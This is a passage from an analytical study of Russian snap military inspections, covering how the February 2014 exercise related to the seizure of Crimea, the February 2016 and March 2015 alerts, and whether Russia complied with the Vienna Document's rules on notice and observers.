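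The new leadership had something to gain from admitting the published faults, which makes them weaker evidence than they first seem. They still count as evidence, because an army interested only in frightening its neighbours would be unlikely to tell journalists that most of its aircraft could not fly. Putin also kept asking for more inspections. In December 2013 he wanted them in every branch and district, according to Interfax's *Surprise inspections will continue in Russian Armed Forces* (2013).

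### Signals and rehearsals

Publicity can help distinguish inspections meant as a signal to other states from those meant to test the army, since a signal has to reach its intended audience. Of the eight inspections in the spring of 2013, Russian media covered only two extensively, the March exercise on the Black Sea and the May air defence exercise. Wilk connects both with Moscow's disputes with Washington over Syria and American missile defence. The other six received little attention, which is consistent with testing readiness. Wilk concluded in June 2013 that foreign policy was a secondary motive.

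That became harder to believe after Russia seized Crimea during the inspection of February 2014. Roger McDermott (2016), in *Putin Orders ‘Snap Inspection’ Exercise in Southern Military District*, writes that Russia regularly used massive snap exercises after the annexation to send signals to other states. The choice of locations supports this. The December 2014 inspection took place in Kaliningrad, between Poland and Lithuania, and the forces there exercised with Iskander ballistic missiles. The March 2015 inspection began during a Norwegian exercise, and Espen Stiberg, in *Russian Snap Military Exercise in March of 2015*, concludes that it both tested the forces and showed NATO what the reforms had achieved. Anthony notes that in 2014 both sides accused each other of using exercises to intimidate.

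The suspicion that exercises are rehearsals is a separate issue, because an army can practise an invasion without wanting anyone to notice. Norberg and Simpson set political signals aside and ask what Russian exercises show about the ability to fight. They reason that the number of tanks is a weak measure of what a force can do, and that past wars are a poor guide to the next one. The largest exercises are the best peacetime evidence, because the staffs have to make soldiers, equipment and command work together. Norberg and Simpson also assume that the imagined enemy in a major exercise is always the army of an equal power, even when the ministry says it is terrorists.

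Their scale for matching exercises to wars draws on a 2019 study by Norberg and Martin Goliath for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An armed conflict takes at least a brigade or division, a local war takes an army, and a regional war takes the combined forces of a whole military district, with several armies, an air army and a fleet. By this measure, the 7,000 troops of February 2013 practised for an armed conflict, and the five land armies and the Pacific Fleet in the July inspection practised for a regional war. Wilk's estimate from the spring falls between these levels, as he thought the units that had passed their tests could fight another war on the scale of Georgia without long, visible preparations.

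If Norberg and Simpson are right, testing and rehearsing are the same activity. An army that checks whether it can move a brigade 3,000 kilometres and fight on arrival has also practised doing so. The exercise does not show whether the government plans to use that ability. Norberg and Simpson are careful to speak of "potential", and they admit that outsiders can hardly judge how much the troops learned.

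Gerasimov counted 24 large inspections by late 2017, and NATO names only one of them, in February 2014, as cover for an attack. NATO's other example, the Kavkaz exercise before the Georgian war, was scheduled. This record suggests some caution about treating any single inspection as a sign of invasion, although odds of one in 24 are still uncomfortably high for a country on Russia's border.

### February 2016

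The February 2016 inspection drew all of these interpretations within days. TASS reported in *Snap combat readiness checks begin in Russia’s southern military district* (2016) that the Southern district went on alert at 05:00 on 8 February by Putin's decision. The district borders Georgia and eastern Ukraine, and the Russian army counts occupied Crimea as part of it. Parts of the Central district joined in support.

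Anatoly Antonov, a deputy defence minister, gave the official size of the exercise as 8,500 troops, 900 pieces of hardware, 200 aircraft and 50 ships. In TASS's *Russian snap check to involve 8,500 troops, 900 hardware units, 50 ships*, he says the exercise was below the Vienna Document's thresholds, but that Russia had told its European partners through the OSCE anyway, as a gesture of goodwill. The ministry also briefed foreign attachés in Moscow and promised them another briefing after the exercise. It informed China and South Korea as well, because troops from the Central district took part.

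Over the next three days the air force moved 48 aircraft and 24 helicopters to forward airfields. Transport aircraft carried troops up to 3,000 kilometres, and the forces spread out over 18 training grounds. Shoigu told Putin on 11 February that the army had reinforced its air and air defence forces in Crimea to meet an imaginary "massive air attack", TASS reported. The Black Sea Fleet and paratroopers practised defending the coast and landing on it. Command posts for territorial defence opened in Rostov, Sevastopol and Simferopol.

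Parts of the official account are inconsistent. Antonov said publicly that the exercises trained troops to deal with terrorists and disasters, while Shoigu had ordered the air force to prepare for massive air raids. Antonov announced 50 ships, and Gerasimov later counted 88 vessels at sea, according to TASS's *88 combat vessels, boats put to sea*. Gerasimov's count includes boats and service ships, so both figures could be correct. Antonov also announced 900 pieces of hardware, but he did not say how many were armoured combat vehicles, so it is unclear whether the exercises reached the threshold of 500 such vehicles that requires notice.

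Pavel Felgenhauer (2016), in *Sudden Massive Snap Exercise and Mobilization of Russian Forces in Black Sea*, thought the inspection closely resembled a deployment for war against Turkey. Turkish fighters had shot down a Russian bomber in November 2015, and Moscow feared that Turkey would send troops into Syria. Felgenhauer reasoned from the choice of forces that Ukraine was not the opponent. Against Ukraine, Russia would have put both districts in the front line, and it would not have needed to practise against massive air raids, because Ukraine's small, outdated air force could not mount any. The alert also included the Caspian Flotilla, whose ships had recently fired cruise missiles into Syria. The ministry did not give an end date when the inspection began.

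Reactions in Kyiv varied. Viktor Muzhenko, chief of the Ukrainian general staff, passed on Russia's explanation that this was preparation for the summer's exercises and said the army would stay on the lookout. Oleksandr Turchynov, secretary of the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, said Russia was actively preparing for hostilities.

McDermott's more moderate reading fits the evidence best. The Southern district was due to host the Kavkaz exercise later that year, and an early trial would help the General Staff plan it. The inspection also gave the army useful information, such as how fast transport aircraft could bring in reinforcements from the Central district. Its timing and improbable scenario also made it a warning to Turkey and others.

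No attack on Turkey or new offensive in Ukraine followed, and by 16 February McDermott was describing the inspection as an event of the previous week. This counts against Turchynov's reading more than Felgenhauer's, because Felgenhauer expected the troops to fight only if Turkey moved first. Other governments could not have settled the question from Antonov's notice, which gave only the basic parameters and came when the troops were already moving. The purpose Antonov stated in public also did not match Shoigu's orders.

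## The February 2014 exercise and the seizure of Crimea

The alert for the February 2014 inspection sounded at 14:00 Moscow time on 26 February, and armed men seized the Crimean parliament about sixteen hours later. The first Russian troops had set out for Crimea several days before the alert, which makes it harder to judge whether the exercise was a cover for the operation, as many writers have said.

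### Troop movements before the order

Crimea was an autonomous region of Ukraine with about two million people, many of them ethnic Russians. Russia based its Black Sea Fleet there, at Sevastopol, under agreements with Ukraine. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study, puts the fleet's strength at roughly 12,000 people. The fleet's only infantry was the 810th marine brigade, which had no tanks or artillery. Ukraine had 41 tanks and between 15,000 and 18,800 troops on the peninsula, most of them in the navy.

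On 20 February, protests in Kyiv turned into deadly fighting, and Russian and Ukrainian forces went on alert. President Viktor Yanukovych, an ally of Moscow, fled the capital the next day, and parliament removed him on 22 February. Putin later said in a Russian documentary that he decided that night, at a meeting with his security chiefs, to start work on returning Crimea to Russia. According to the German broadcaster DW, the medal Russian soldiers received for the operation bears an earlier start date, 20 February.

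On 22 and 23 February, battalions of airborne troops and Spetsnaz, the army's elite reconnaissance infantry, left their bases. Some flew to the Russian side of the strait between Russia and Crimea. On 24 February, marines of the 810th brigade drove armoured vehicles into the centre of Sevastopol, in breach of the basing rules, on the day the city council installed a Russian citizen as mayor. On 25 February, the landing ship Nikolai Filchenkov brought in about 200 special forces soldiers, whom Kofman and colleagues count among the troops who carried out the covert takeover.

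Ukraine dates the build-up even earlier. In its case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, it says that transport aircraft brought paratroopers to Crimea in late January and that nine more military aircraft followed on 2 February. Putin insists that nobody thought of separating Crimea from Ukraine until Yanukovych fell, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Putin says he was prepared to raise nuclear alert during Crimea crisis*. If the flights were preparation for taking Crimea, his account is false. But the January flights are a claim by one party to the case, and they could have had other purposes, such as security for the Winter Olympics in nearby Sochi. Ukrinform's *Ukraine v. Russia (re Crimea)* reports that the court found Ukraine's account coherent and considered the growth of Russian forces from January to March. However, its ruling concerned Russia's control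 of the peninsula, not individual flights.

Even without the disputed January flights, the operation was at least three days old when the inspection began.

### From the alert to the closing of the peninsula

Shoigu announced the inspection on the afternoon of 26 February. It covered the Western district, one army from the Central district, and the commands of the airborne troops, transport aircraft, long-range bombers and aerospace defence. According to Russia Beyond the Headlines' *Russian military drills “unrelated” to Ukraine events* (2014), he said it involved more than 150,000 people, up to 880 tanks and about 80 warships. The exercise was to run in two stages until 3 March, and troops were to return to their bases by 7 March.

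Sukhov (2014) reported that pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian crowds faced each other that day outside the parliament in Simferopol, the Crimean capital. In Russia, about 40 heavy transport aircraft took off from Ulyanovsk, on the Volga. Many of them flew troops to Anapa, just across the water from Crimea.

At 04:30 on 27 February, soldiers without insignia stormed Crimea's parliament and government buildings. Kofman and colleagues count 50 special forces soldiers posing as a local militia, while Ukraine says there were more than 100, from an airborne special forces regiment and an air assault division. Militiamen then rounded up the deputies, who dismissed the regional government, appointed the pro-Russian politician Sergei Aksyonov to lead a new one and called a referendum. By that night, riot police loyal to Yanukovych and Cossacks from Russia had closed the main roads from the mainland, and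 about 300 Russian troops had surrounded the Belbek airbase.

Ukraine also says that 4,500 troops landed at another airfield that afternoon on nine flights. That would be 500 troops per flight, about ten times the average load in the July 2013 inspection, so either the number of troops is too high or the number of flights is too low.

On 28 February, eight Russian attack helicopters and three transport helicopters crossed into Crimea without permission. Ukraine sent up fighters, which deterred more helicopters from following. Russian forces seized Simferopol airport and began flying in airborne units, while the fleet blockaded Ukrainian warships in harbour. Kofman and colleagues estimate that Russia had by then contained the Ukrainian garrison with one incomplete marine brigade and several hundred special forces soldiers.

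The table lists the Russian exercises and the events in Crimea through March. The dates for Crimea come mainly from Kofman and colleagues. The dates for the later exercises come from *The Use of Russia's Military in the Crimean Crisis* (Norberg, 2014), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, and from Army Recognition (2014).

| Dates | In Crimea | In Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Landing ships bring reinforcements, which surround more Ukrainian bases. | The upper house of parliament approves the use of troops in Ukraine. |
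| 3–4 March | The sieges continue. | Putin watches the end of the exercise near St Petersburg and orders the troops back to base. |
| 6 March | Infantry and artillery start to arrive by ferry. The Crimean parliament moves the referendum to 16 March. | Air defence drills begin in the Western district with about 3,500 troops. |
| 11–14 March | The Crimean parliament declares independence. | An airborne division holds a readiness check with 4,000 troops. |
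| 16–18 March | The referendum takes place, and Russia annexes Crimea. | |

### Whether the exercise put the troops in place

Screening means using one military activity to hide, explain or draw attention away from another. Applied to February 2014, the term covers four claims: that the exercise positioned troops for the operation in Crimea, hid their movement, drew attention elsewhere, and deterred Ukraine and others from responding. Each claim needs its own evidence. They also partly conflict, because publicity that deters a response also leads other governments to watch the troops more closely.

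Anton Lavrov's chapter in *Brothers Armed*, a 2014 book on the military side of the Ukrainian crisis, is an early and influential source. According to Anthony, Lavrov writes that the exercise positioned forces that later took part in the operation and provided a "smokescreen" for special forces and airborne troops on their way to Crimea. Kofman and colleagues reach similar conclusions, but they rely on the same book for much of their chronology, so the two accounts are not independent.

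The flights from Ulyanovsk are the best evidence that the exercise was used to position forces for the seizure of Crimea. The alert included the airborne troops and the transport aircraft, so any airborne unit had an official reason to load up and fly that afternoon. The stated plan was to move paratroopers and Spetsnaz north, but many of the aircraft flew south. Most of the reinforcements that later reached Crimea were airborne soldiers.

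Ukraine's identification of units supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Ukraine says that men from the 76th airborne division, based at Pskov in the Western district, were surrounding an air force unit near Sevastopol by 05:30 on 27 February. Around noon that day, TASS's *Russian airborne troops, marines move to training grounds in urgent drills* (2014) reported that paratroopers from Pskov were heading to an airfield to board their aircraft. Both reports can be true, since a division can send one unit ahead of another. But unless the men near Sevastopol had left before the alert, they would have had well under a day to assemble, fly and deploy.

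The force that took the parliament did not depend on the exercise, because the special forces from the Filchenkov had landed the day before the alert and the marines were already based in Sevastopol. Business Standard reported that the troops sent to Ukraine left from ports and airfields in the Southern district, which was not part of the inspection. The exercise may still have played a role, because Anapa is in the Southern district, and paratroopers from the Volga who changed aircraft or boarded ships there would have appeared to come from the south.

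The exercise therefore probably brought forward some of the airborne reinforcements, but not the troops who made the first and riskiest moves. Earlier inspections may have helped those troops more. In his essay for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), Golts describes an inspection in spring 2013 that sent a special forces regiment, paratroopers and a Spetsnaz brigade to the Black Sea coast while landing ships put to sea with marines. He considers the Crimean operation an exact repeat of it. Kofman and colleagues also credit the previous year's inspections with enabling the army to move so quickly.

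### Whether it hid their movement

Forty transport aircraft leaving one airfield would normally interest foreign intelligence services, but such flights are expected during an inspection of the transport fleet. Kofman and colleagues argue that a covert invasion needs a plausible reason for unusual troop movements, and that Russia's habit of surprise inspections supplied one. The inspection also gave the Defence Ministry an excuse to keep destinations secret. On 27 February it told TASS that the paratroopers' landing grounds would become known only after take-off.

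This cover was not yet in place between 22 and 25 February, and the movements of those days did not stay secret. International Business Times reported at the time on the arrival of the Filchenkov and the flights to Anapa. Ukraine's foreign ministry protested to Moscow about Black Sea Fleet movements between 21 and 23 February.

Russia explained these movements as protection for its bases, without relying on the inspection. On 28 February, it replied to the protest that the vehicles had moved to protect two of the fleet's airfields. Putin later described the same pretext for the main force. According to EMPR's *How Russia Seized Crimea. Putin’s Confessions* (2015), a Ukrainian activist site's account of the documentary, he said he had sent special forces, marines and paratroopers under the guise of strengthening the guard on Russian bases.

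The basing agreements also helped Russia. Kofman and colleagues think the agreements left it ample room to bring in more troops, and they report that the new government in Kyiv was surprised by how little it could do about the arrivals. Ukraine told the court that the limit for 2014 was 10,936 troops and that any increase needed its consent. Once ashore, the soldiers passed as local militia or police.

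The Ukrainian leadership knew by 28 February that Russian special forces were arriving. It greatly overestimated the size of the Russian force, whereas concealment would have led it to underestimate. Ihor Tenyukh, the acting defence minister, told colleagues that day that Russia had more than 20,000 combat troops in Crimea, several times the number Kofman and colleagues describe. The Ukrainians did not know how far Russia meant to go, and the exercise added to that uncertainty. It also gave some cover to the troop flights of 26 February and the days after, but none to the opening moves.

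### Whether it drew attention away from Crimea

In an article published while the operation was still going on, Norberg argued that the exercise was a diversion. He observed that Russian officials seemed to want the world to notice its size. They listed 150,000 troops, three armies and hundreds of tanks and aircraft, but said little about how many of these troops had left their barracks. Open sources reported "business as usual" in the Southern district. This surprised Norberg, because the district lies next to Crimea, is the natural place to stage an operation there and has the most combat-ready troops in the army. He concluded that the attention drawn to the exercise in the north helped the infiltration in the south. According to an article on the website War on the Rocks, which takes up his argument, the exercise distracted the Ukrainian government as well as Western analysts and intelligence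 agencies.

The lack of a new alert in the Southern district is weaker evidence of deception than it seems. The district was already at high readiness because of the Olympics, so it could support an operation without one. A genuine inspection of two other districts would also have looked the same to outside observers.

Crimea stayed in the news despite the exercise. The Moscow Times' *Alarm in Ukraine as Putin Puts Russian Troops on Alert* (2014) carried a photograph of the rallies in Simferopol and quoted Shoigu as saying that Russia was watching events in Crimea carefully and taking measures to protect the fleet's facilities. His remarks, made in the same announcement as the alert, could be read as a sign of a move against Crimea.

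On 27 February, when armed men already held the Crimean parliament, the American ambassador to the OSCE, Daniel Baer, asked Russia about the exercise's purpose, course and duration, according to the United States Mission to the OSCE's *Statement on Russian Military Exercise* (2014). Russia had notified the exercise the day before, and several other delegations had also raised it. Diplomats therefore spent time on the exercise, but their questions do not show that any government overlooked Crimea. Better evidence would be that a government moved a satellite or a team of analysts from the south to the north. Norberg's article, written without access to intelligence files, contains no such evidence.

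There is better evidence that the exercise made the Ukrainian government worry about a second front. When ministers in Kyiv discussed Crimea on 28 February, they spent much of the time on the Russian troops along Ukraine's northern and eastern borders.

### Whether it deterred a response

The evidence for deterrence is stronger, because there is a record of what the people Russia was trying to deter said at the time. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council met on 28 February, and Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* (2019) contains an abridged English transcript. Tenyukh told the council that Russia had massed troops along the border under the guise of training. He warned that if they crossed into the Chernihiv region in the morning, they could be in Kyiv by evening. He thought that Ukraine could assemble about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers from the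 whole country, and that sending them to Crimea would leave the capital open to attack.

Others feared that any shot fired in Crimea would give Russia its excuse. Arseniy Yatsenyuk, the prime minister, recalled that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 in the name of protecting its citizens. Valentyn Nalyvaichenko, the head of the security service, said that the Americans and Germans were asking Kyiv not to act because their intelligence suggested that Putin would respond with a large land invasion. During the meeting, the speaker of the Russian parliament's lower house telephoned Oleksandr Turchynov, the acting president, with threats from Putin, which Turchynov took to mean that Russian troops might go beyond Crimea. When Turchynov put martial law to the vote, he was the only one in favour. Russian Defense Policy (2015) quotes Lavrov's similar conclusion that the government gave up trying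 to regain control of Crimea "so as not to risk a full-blown Russian invasion".

The Russian force Tenyukh described resembles the one in the exercise Shoigu had announced two days earlier. The table compares Shoigu's figures with Tenyukh's, which the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports in more detail than the abridged transcript does.

| | Shoigu, whole exercise | Tenyukh, threat to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
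| People | over 150,000, of whom 38,000 came under the Vienna Document | 38,000 |
| Tanks | up to 880 | 761 |
| Aircraft | about 90 | 90 |
| Helicopters | 120 | up to 130 |
| Warships | about 80 | 80 |

The figures for people, aircraft and ships match too closely to be a coincidence, so Tenyukh's ministry had probably taken some of its numbers from Moscow. If so, the council treated troops exercising all over European Russia, as far north as the Arctic, as an invasion force on Ukraine's border. Later Ukrainian figures support this suspicion. On 12 March the council's secretary, Andriy Parubiy, reported over 80,000 Russian troops at the border but only up to 270 tanks, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Ukraine is Facing the Threat of Full-Scale Invasion from Various Directions* (2014). He counted twice as many people as Tenyukh had, but about a third as many tanks. Kofman and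 colleagues put the force at more than 40,000 by April.

The exercise could deter even if the numbers were wrong, as long as the ministers believed them. But it is unclear whether they would have fought without it. Tenyukh expected at most 2,000 of the 15,000 troops in Crimea to obey an order to shoot. The navy's loyalty was in doubt, the treasury was empty, and the interior minister thought most Crimeans were on Russia's side. Kofman and colleagues are unsure that any action would have succeeded. Russia's 2008 war with Georgia also gave the ministers reason to fear an invasion, even without the exercise.

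The transcript is biased. It became public in February 2016, when Turchynov was secretary of the council, and it shows him as the only leader who wanted to fight, while giving the others a respectable reason not to. Still, they discussed the border troops repeatedly and in detail, and the defence minister cited the threat to Kyiv as a reason not to send his few usable soldiers south. The exercise was probably one of several reasons for restraint, any of which would have been enough.

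It is less clear that the exercise deterred anyone else. Norberg thought it was meant to dissuade outsiders from intervening, but Yatsenyuk told the council that no country was ready to help Ukraine militarily. The exercise seems to have influenced Western governments mainly by leading them to urge caution on Kyiv. Kofman and colleagues add that Western officials mistook Russia's denials for a sign that it wanted a settlement, which gave them another reason for this advice.

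Golts writes that after the inspection ended, Russia left troops near the border on what it called separate unit exercises. He believes their first purpose was to pin Ukrainian forces in the east so that Kyiv could not send them to Crimea.

### Shoigu's denial

Shoigu said on 26 February that the inspection and the events in Ukraine were "not linked in any way". Antonov, his deputy, added that the ministry had planned the exercise long before and saw no need to change the date. He said that the drills would take place near several borders and that nobody would have speculated about a similar exercise near Finland. On 4 March, Putin also said that the exercise was planned and had nothing to do with Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Key issues of Putin's Press Conference on Tuesday, March 4* (2014).

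Some of this is plausible. By its own count, Russia had held a larger inspection seven months earlier. The exercise also ended on the announced day, although some reports described Putin's order to return to base as a concession. Antonov may have been telling the truth about the planning, since a staff could hardly have prepared an inspection of this size from scratch in the three days after Putin's meeting with his security chiefs.

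But an exercise planned for one purpose can be used for another. Putin chose the date of the order after he had decided to take Crimea, while his special forces were already landing there. He very likely considered how 150,000 troops on alert would look to Kyiv. MPR News' *Russia war games over Ukraine prompt US warning* (2014) described the exercise on its first day as an apparent show of force to the new Ukrainian authorities and the West.

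The rest of the official account also weakens Shoigu's denial that the exercise was linked to events in Ukraine. On the day he made it, he also announced measures to protect the fleet's facilities, and Putin later admitted that this protection was the pretext for sending in troops. At a press conference on 4 March, Putin said that no Russian soldiers were taking part in the takeover, which he later admitted was false. The General Staff may have first drawn up the exercise for unrelated reasons, but Shoigu's denial is not credible about why Putin ordered it that week.

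### The OSCE visit that could not enter Crimea

Ukraine used paragraph 18 of the Vienna Document, which no state had used before. It allows a government to invite others to visit an area of its territory where military activity causes concern. The host decides how many people to invite and pays their costs inside the country. States can still demand an explanation through the separate procedure for unusual activities.

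The OSCE's Permanent Council and its Forum for Security Co-operation, which handles military questions, discussed Ukraine's request jointly on 4 March. The next day, 18 states agreed to send 35 unarmed military personnel, according to OSCE (2014). By 9 March, 56 people from 30 states were taking part, and all 30 states belonged to NATO or the European Union. Russia did not take part, and it could not use the Permanent Council's consensus rule to block the visit, because a voluntary visit needs no mandate from the council, according to TASS's *OSCE military observers to wait in Kherson for permission to visit Crimea* (2014).

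The visitors first tried to enter Crimea on 6 March, at Armyansk on the road from the mainland. They found two checkpoints, one Ukrainian and one held by military personnel the OSCE could not identify, according to the OSCE's *Attempt to visit Crimea aborted at Armyansk crossing* (2014). They failed again the next day. On 8 March someone fired warning shots as the visitors approached Armyansk, and they drove back to the city of Kherson. Nobody was hurt, according to The Moscow Times' *Shots Fired as OSCE Mission Refused Entry to Crimea* (2014).

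Russia did not lose the element of surprise by turning the visitors away at Armyansk, contrary to what Darilek's "double bind" argument would predict. Russian forces had already controlled the peninsula for a week, and every government taking part in the visit knew it. The men at the checkpoint also wore no insignia, so Russia could turn the visitors away without formally refusing them.

Moscow answered direct questions about its troops more politely. On 28 February it told Kyiv that the fleet was protecting its airfields, although the European Court of Human Rights later saw no evidence of a threat to Russian troops there. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Accuses Russia of Military Buildup* (2014) reported that on 12 March Antonov denied any build-up on the border and accepted a Ukrainian request to fly a surveillance aircraft over Russian territory. Such a flight could help Kyiv count the troops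 that might invade next, but it came too late to affect events in Crimea.

Ukraine then redirected the visitors to the south and east of the mainland, where it feared further Russian moves. The OSCE's *Ukraine requests continuation of visit by unarmed personnel* (2014) lists 50 people for this second stage, which lasted until 16 March. Kyiv extended the visit once more, to 20 March. When Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March, 42 visitors from 24 states were still in Ukraine, and none had got past the checkpoints.

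## Whether the snap exercises broke the rules

Russia notified the other OSCE states of the February 2014 inspection, though many accounts leave this out and call the exercise unannounced. On 27 February the American ambassador, Daniel Baer, acknowledged a Vienna Document notification that Russia had sent the day before, according to the United States Mission to the OSCE. Russia sent it on the day the alert sounded, as the no-notice exception requires.

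Critics of the snap inspections make three charges, often without distinguishing them: that Russia broke the text of the Vienna Document, that it used the no-notice exception for purposes it was never meant to serve, and that it reported false numbers. The evidence that Russia misused the exception is strong. The case that it breached the text is serious but unproven, and concerns the absence of observers more than the lack of notice. False reporting is the hardest charge to establish because the totals Russia gave the press measure something different from the totals it was required to give other governments.

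### How 150,000 troops became 38,000

Baer cited press reports in which Antonov, the deputy defence minister, said the February exercise involved over 110,000 troops, 38,000 of them subject to the Vienna Document. Shoigu's higher total of 150,000 was also known in Vienna by the time Baer spoke. On these figures, only a quarter to a third of the force was subject to the document.

Several counting rules can reduce the notifiable total this much. Sailors and aircrews do not count, and the inspection included about 80 warships and the bomber, transport aircraft and aerospace defence commands. Soldiers count only when they are in the field. A brigade that goes on alert and checks its vehicles but stays in barracks is part of the inspection but not of a notifiable activity, so alerting a whole military district can add tens of thousands of people to the ministry's total and none to the notice.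 The Central district, which contributed one army, lies on both sides of the Urals, and units that train east of them are outside the zone.

The rule about a single operational command leaves the most room for choice. The General Staff can order one inspection across two districts but give each army or division its own exercise under its own commander, in which case each exercise counts separately.

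The thresholds also apply to the number of troops present at any one time, not the total over the whole exercise. Russia relied on this after Kavkaz 2016, a scheduled exercise. TASS reported that more than 120,000 soldiers and civilians had taken part, but no more than 12,500 at once in the southern area. Lee Litzenberger, the American deputy representative to NATO from 2014 to 2017, cites these figures in *Beyond Zapad 2017* (2017) as part of a pattern of evasion. If the figures were true, though, the exercise stayed at least 500 troops below the observation threshold under the document's counting method.

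A gap between the public total and the notified total therefore does not prove dishonesty. A NATO country would leave its sailors out of the notified total too. The public total for February 2014 may also have been inflated, as the one for July 2013 probably was.

Even after these deductions, 38,000 is more than four times the notice threshold and nearly three times the observation threshold. By giving this figure, Antonov in effect admitted that a large part of the exercise came under the rules, although it does not show how many commands those troops served under. The notice should have given other governments that information, since an alert requires the same full form as a planned exercise. Baer still asked for the number and types of troops and equipment, so either the notice lacked detail or Washington wanted more than the form provides.

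### Whether Russia owed observers in February 2014

This alert sounded at 14:00 on 26 February, so the 72-hour exemption from observation ended at 14:00 on 1 March. The exercise continued until 3 March. If at least 13,000 of the 38,000 troops were still in the field under one command on the afternoon of 1 March, Russia had to let observers in.

Russia seems not to have invited any observers. Shoigu announced at the outset that the exercise would last six days, so the invitation was due with the notice. Baer had received the notice, but on 27 February he was still asking whether Russia planned to invite observers. Litzenberger writes that, according to OSCE data, Russia had never hosted observers at an exercise of more than 13,000 troops.

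Litzenberger also writes that NATO officials told him Russia had declared fewer than 13,000 troops for every exercise since 1991, which is hard to reconcile with Antonov's figure of 38,000. Litzenberger may have meant only scheduled exercises, or the notice may have split the 38,000 into smaller activities, but no foreign observers came in either case.

Russia could defend this in three ways. The first is to measure the exercise's duration from a later time, because troops count only once they are in the field. If the brigades needed 48 hours to load and leave, the field phase began at 14:00 on 28 February and reached exactly 72 hours at 14:00 on 3 March, the day the exercise ended. The airborne units moved much faster, but a few thousand early paratroopers would not have brought the force to 13,000, so the defence could succeed if the heavy brigades were slow.

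Russia could also argue that the 72-hour count restarted with the exercise's second stage, but under the text both stages were part of one activity, which ran past 72 hours. The notification form requires the dates and purpose of each phase of an activity, so a phase is not a new activity. Even if the second stage was a separate activity, the no-notice exception would not cover it. Shoigu had announced both stages on 26 February, so the troops had known about the second for days when it began, and Russia would have owed 42 days' notice of it.

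The last defence is that the 38,000 troops served under several commands, each with fewer than 13,000. Nobody outside the General Staff can disprove this, because it depends on how the staff wrote its orders. But it is the least natural description of an exercise that one minister announced, under a single presidential order and timetable.

Russia therefore probably broke the observation rule. To prove it, a government would need to know how many troops were in the field on 1 March and who commanded them.

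### Whether it matters that 38,000 is just under 40,000

The Vienna Document's strictest ceiling applies to activities involving more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks. Antonov's figure of 38,000 troops and Shoigu's total of up to 880 tanks are both just below those thresholds. In March 2015 the Defence Ministry again announced a figure of 38,000 people.

The difference between 38,000 and 41,000 troops matters legally only if the ceilings cover alerts, and the better reading is that they do not. If they do, Russia would have had to announce a February 2014 exercise of 41,000 troops three months before the first of the new inspections, and a second exercise of that size in March 2015 would have broken the limit of one in three years. At 38,000 troops, each would have counted toward the annual limit of three exercises above 25,000.

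Russian planners may have kept the exercise below 40,000 troops so that it would be lawful on either reading. In *Why Russia's War Games Should Scare Nobody*, the Moscow journalist Alexander Golts (2015) writes that the Vienna Document limits a snap inspection to 38,000 soldiers and 72 hours. The document sets no such cap on troops, and the 72 hours determine only when observers may come. Golts may have inferred the 38,000 figure from the ministry's repeated announcements.

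The repeated figure of 38,000 is weak evidence of planning, because it measures something different in each year. In 2014 it covered only the part of the exercise that came under the document, while in 2015 it covered the whole force, including sailors. A planner worried about the 40,000 ceiling would not have needed to keep the whole 2015 force below it.

### The troops that stayed near Ukraine

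The strongest case that Russia failed to give required notice concerns the weeks after the February inspection, when tens of thousands of Russian troops remained near the Ukrainian border. Russia said that these activities required no notification. In an April 2014 statement, reproduced in Scoop's *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine*, American diplomats replied that the force included enough of the troops and major weapons covered by the document to reach its thresholds. Another American statement, on the OSCE website, more cautiously cited "reports" that the force exceeded the thresholds for both notification and observation.

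The no-notice exception does little to help Russia's case. It lets a state give notice late but still requires notice, and it suspends observation for only three days. A state must also give notice when it moves enough land forces across the zone to concentrate them, even if it is not holding an exercise. Russia's position therefore depended entirely on its forces being counted as below the notification thresholds. If the force had 40,000 troops, as Kofman and colleagues estimate for April, Russia would have had to divide it among at least five commands to keep each below 9,000, and also keep each command's tanks, armoured vehicles and guns below their own thresholds. That is possible in principle but hard to believe of an army massed along one border during one crisis.

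Michael Carpenter, the Pentagon official responsible for Russia and Ukraine, told an OSCE conference in June 2016 that Russia had repeatedly denied reaching the thresholds without explaining why. Carpenter (2016), in *Working Session II*, also complains that in the spring of 2014 Russia refused to accept more inspections after other states had used up its inspection quota early in the year. He adds that Russia boycotted meetings that other states called in April under the procedure for unusual military activities, on the ground that nothing unusual was happening.

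Refusing further inspections was within the rules. Boycotting the meetings is harder to defend, because another state's concern is enough to start the procedure, even if the state with the troops sees nothing unusual. If Carpenter's account is right, Russia's absence from those meetings was a clearer departure from the text than anything critics have shown about the size of its exercises.

Russia has one piece of evidence from on-site inspections. In April 2016 the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the MFA of Russia on the US Department of State’s report* (2016) cited three inspections, by Ukraine, the Netherlands and Turkey, in the parts of the Southern district that border Ukraine. The ministry said none of them had recorded unusual activity or a force above the thresholds. This deserves some weight, because Ukraine had every reason to report any breach its inspectors found. But three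 short inspections cannot establish what happened along the rest of the border or during the rest of the year.

### The Northern Fleet exercise of March 2015

The March 2015 inspection is the best documented test of the rules because the government most affected examined whether Russia had broken them and reached a conclusion.

Norway had been holding an exercise called Joint Viking in Finnmark, its northernmost county, which borders Russia. About 5,000 troops took part, the most there since 1967. That is below the notice threshold, but in a 2012 decision the OSCE asked each state to announce at least one exercise a year, even if none is large enough to require notice. Norway announced Joint Viking and invited Russian inspectors, who did not respond, according to Stiberg.

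At 08:00 Moscow time on 16 March, while the Norwegian troops were still exercising, Russia put its Northern Fleet, parts of the Western district and airborne troops on alert. The next day, units of the Southern district and the Baltic Fleet began exercises. Activity eventually extended from the Arctic islands to Kaliningrad and Crimea, and to Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands in the Pacific. The figures below come from *Russian snap exercises in the High North*, a case study by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia.

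| | Announced on 16 March | Total for 16–21 March |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38,000 | 80,000 |
| Vehicles and heavy weapons | 3,360 | 12,000 |
| Warships | 41, plus 15 submarines | 65 |
| Aircraft and helicopters | 110 | 220 |

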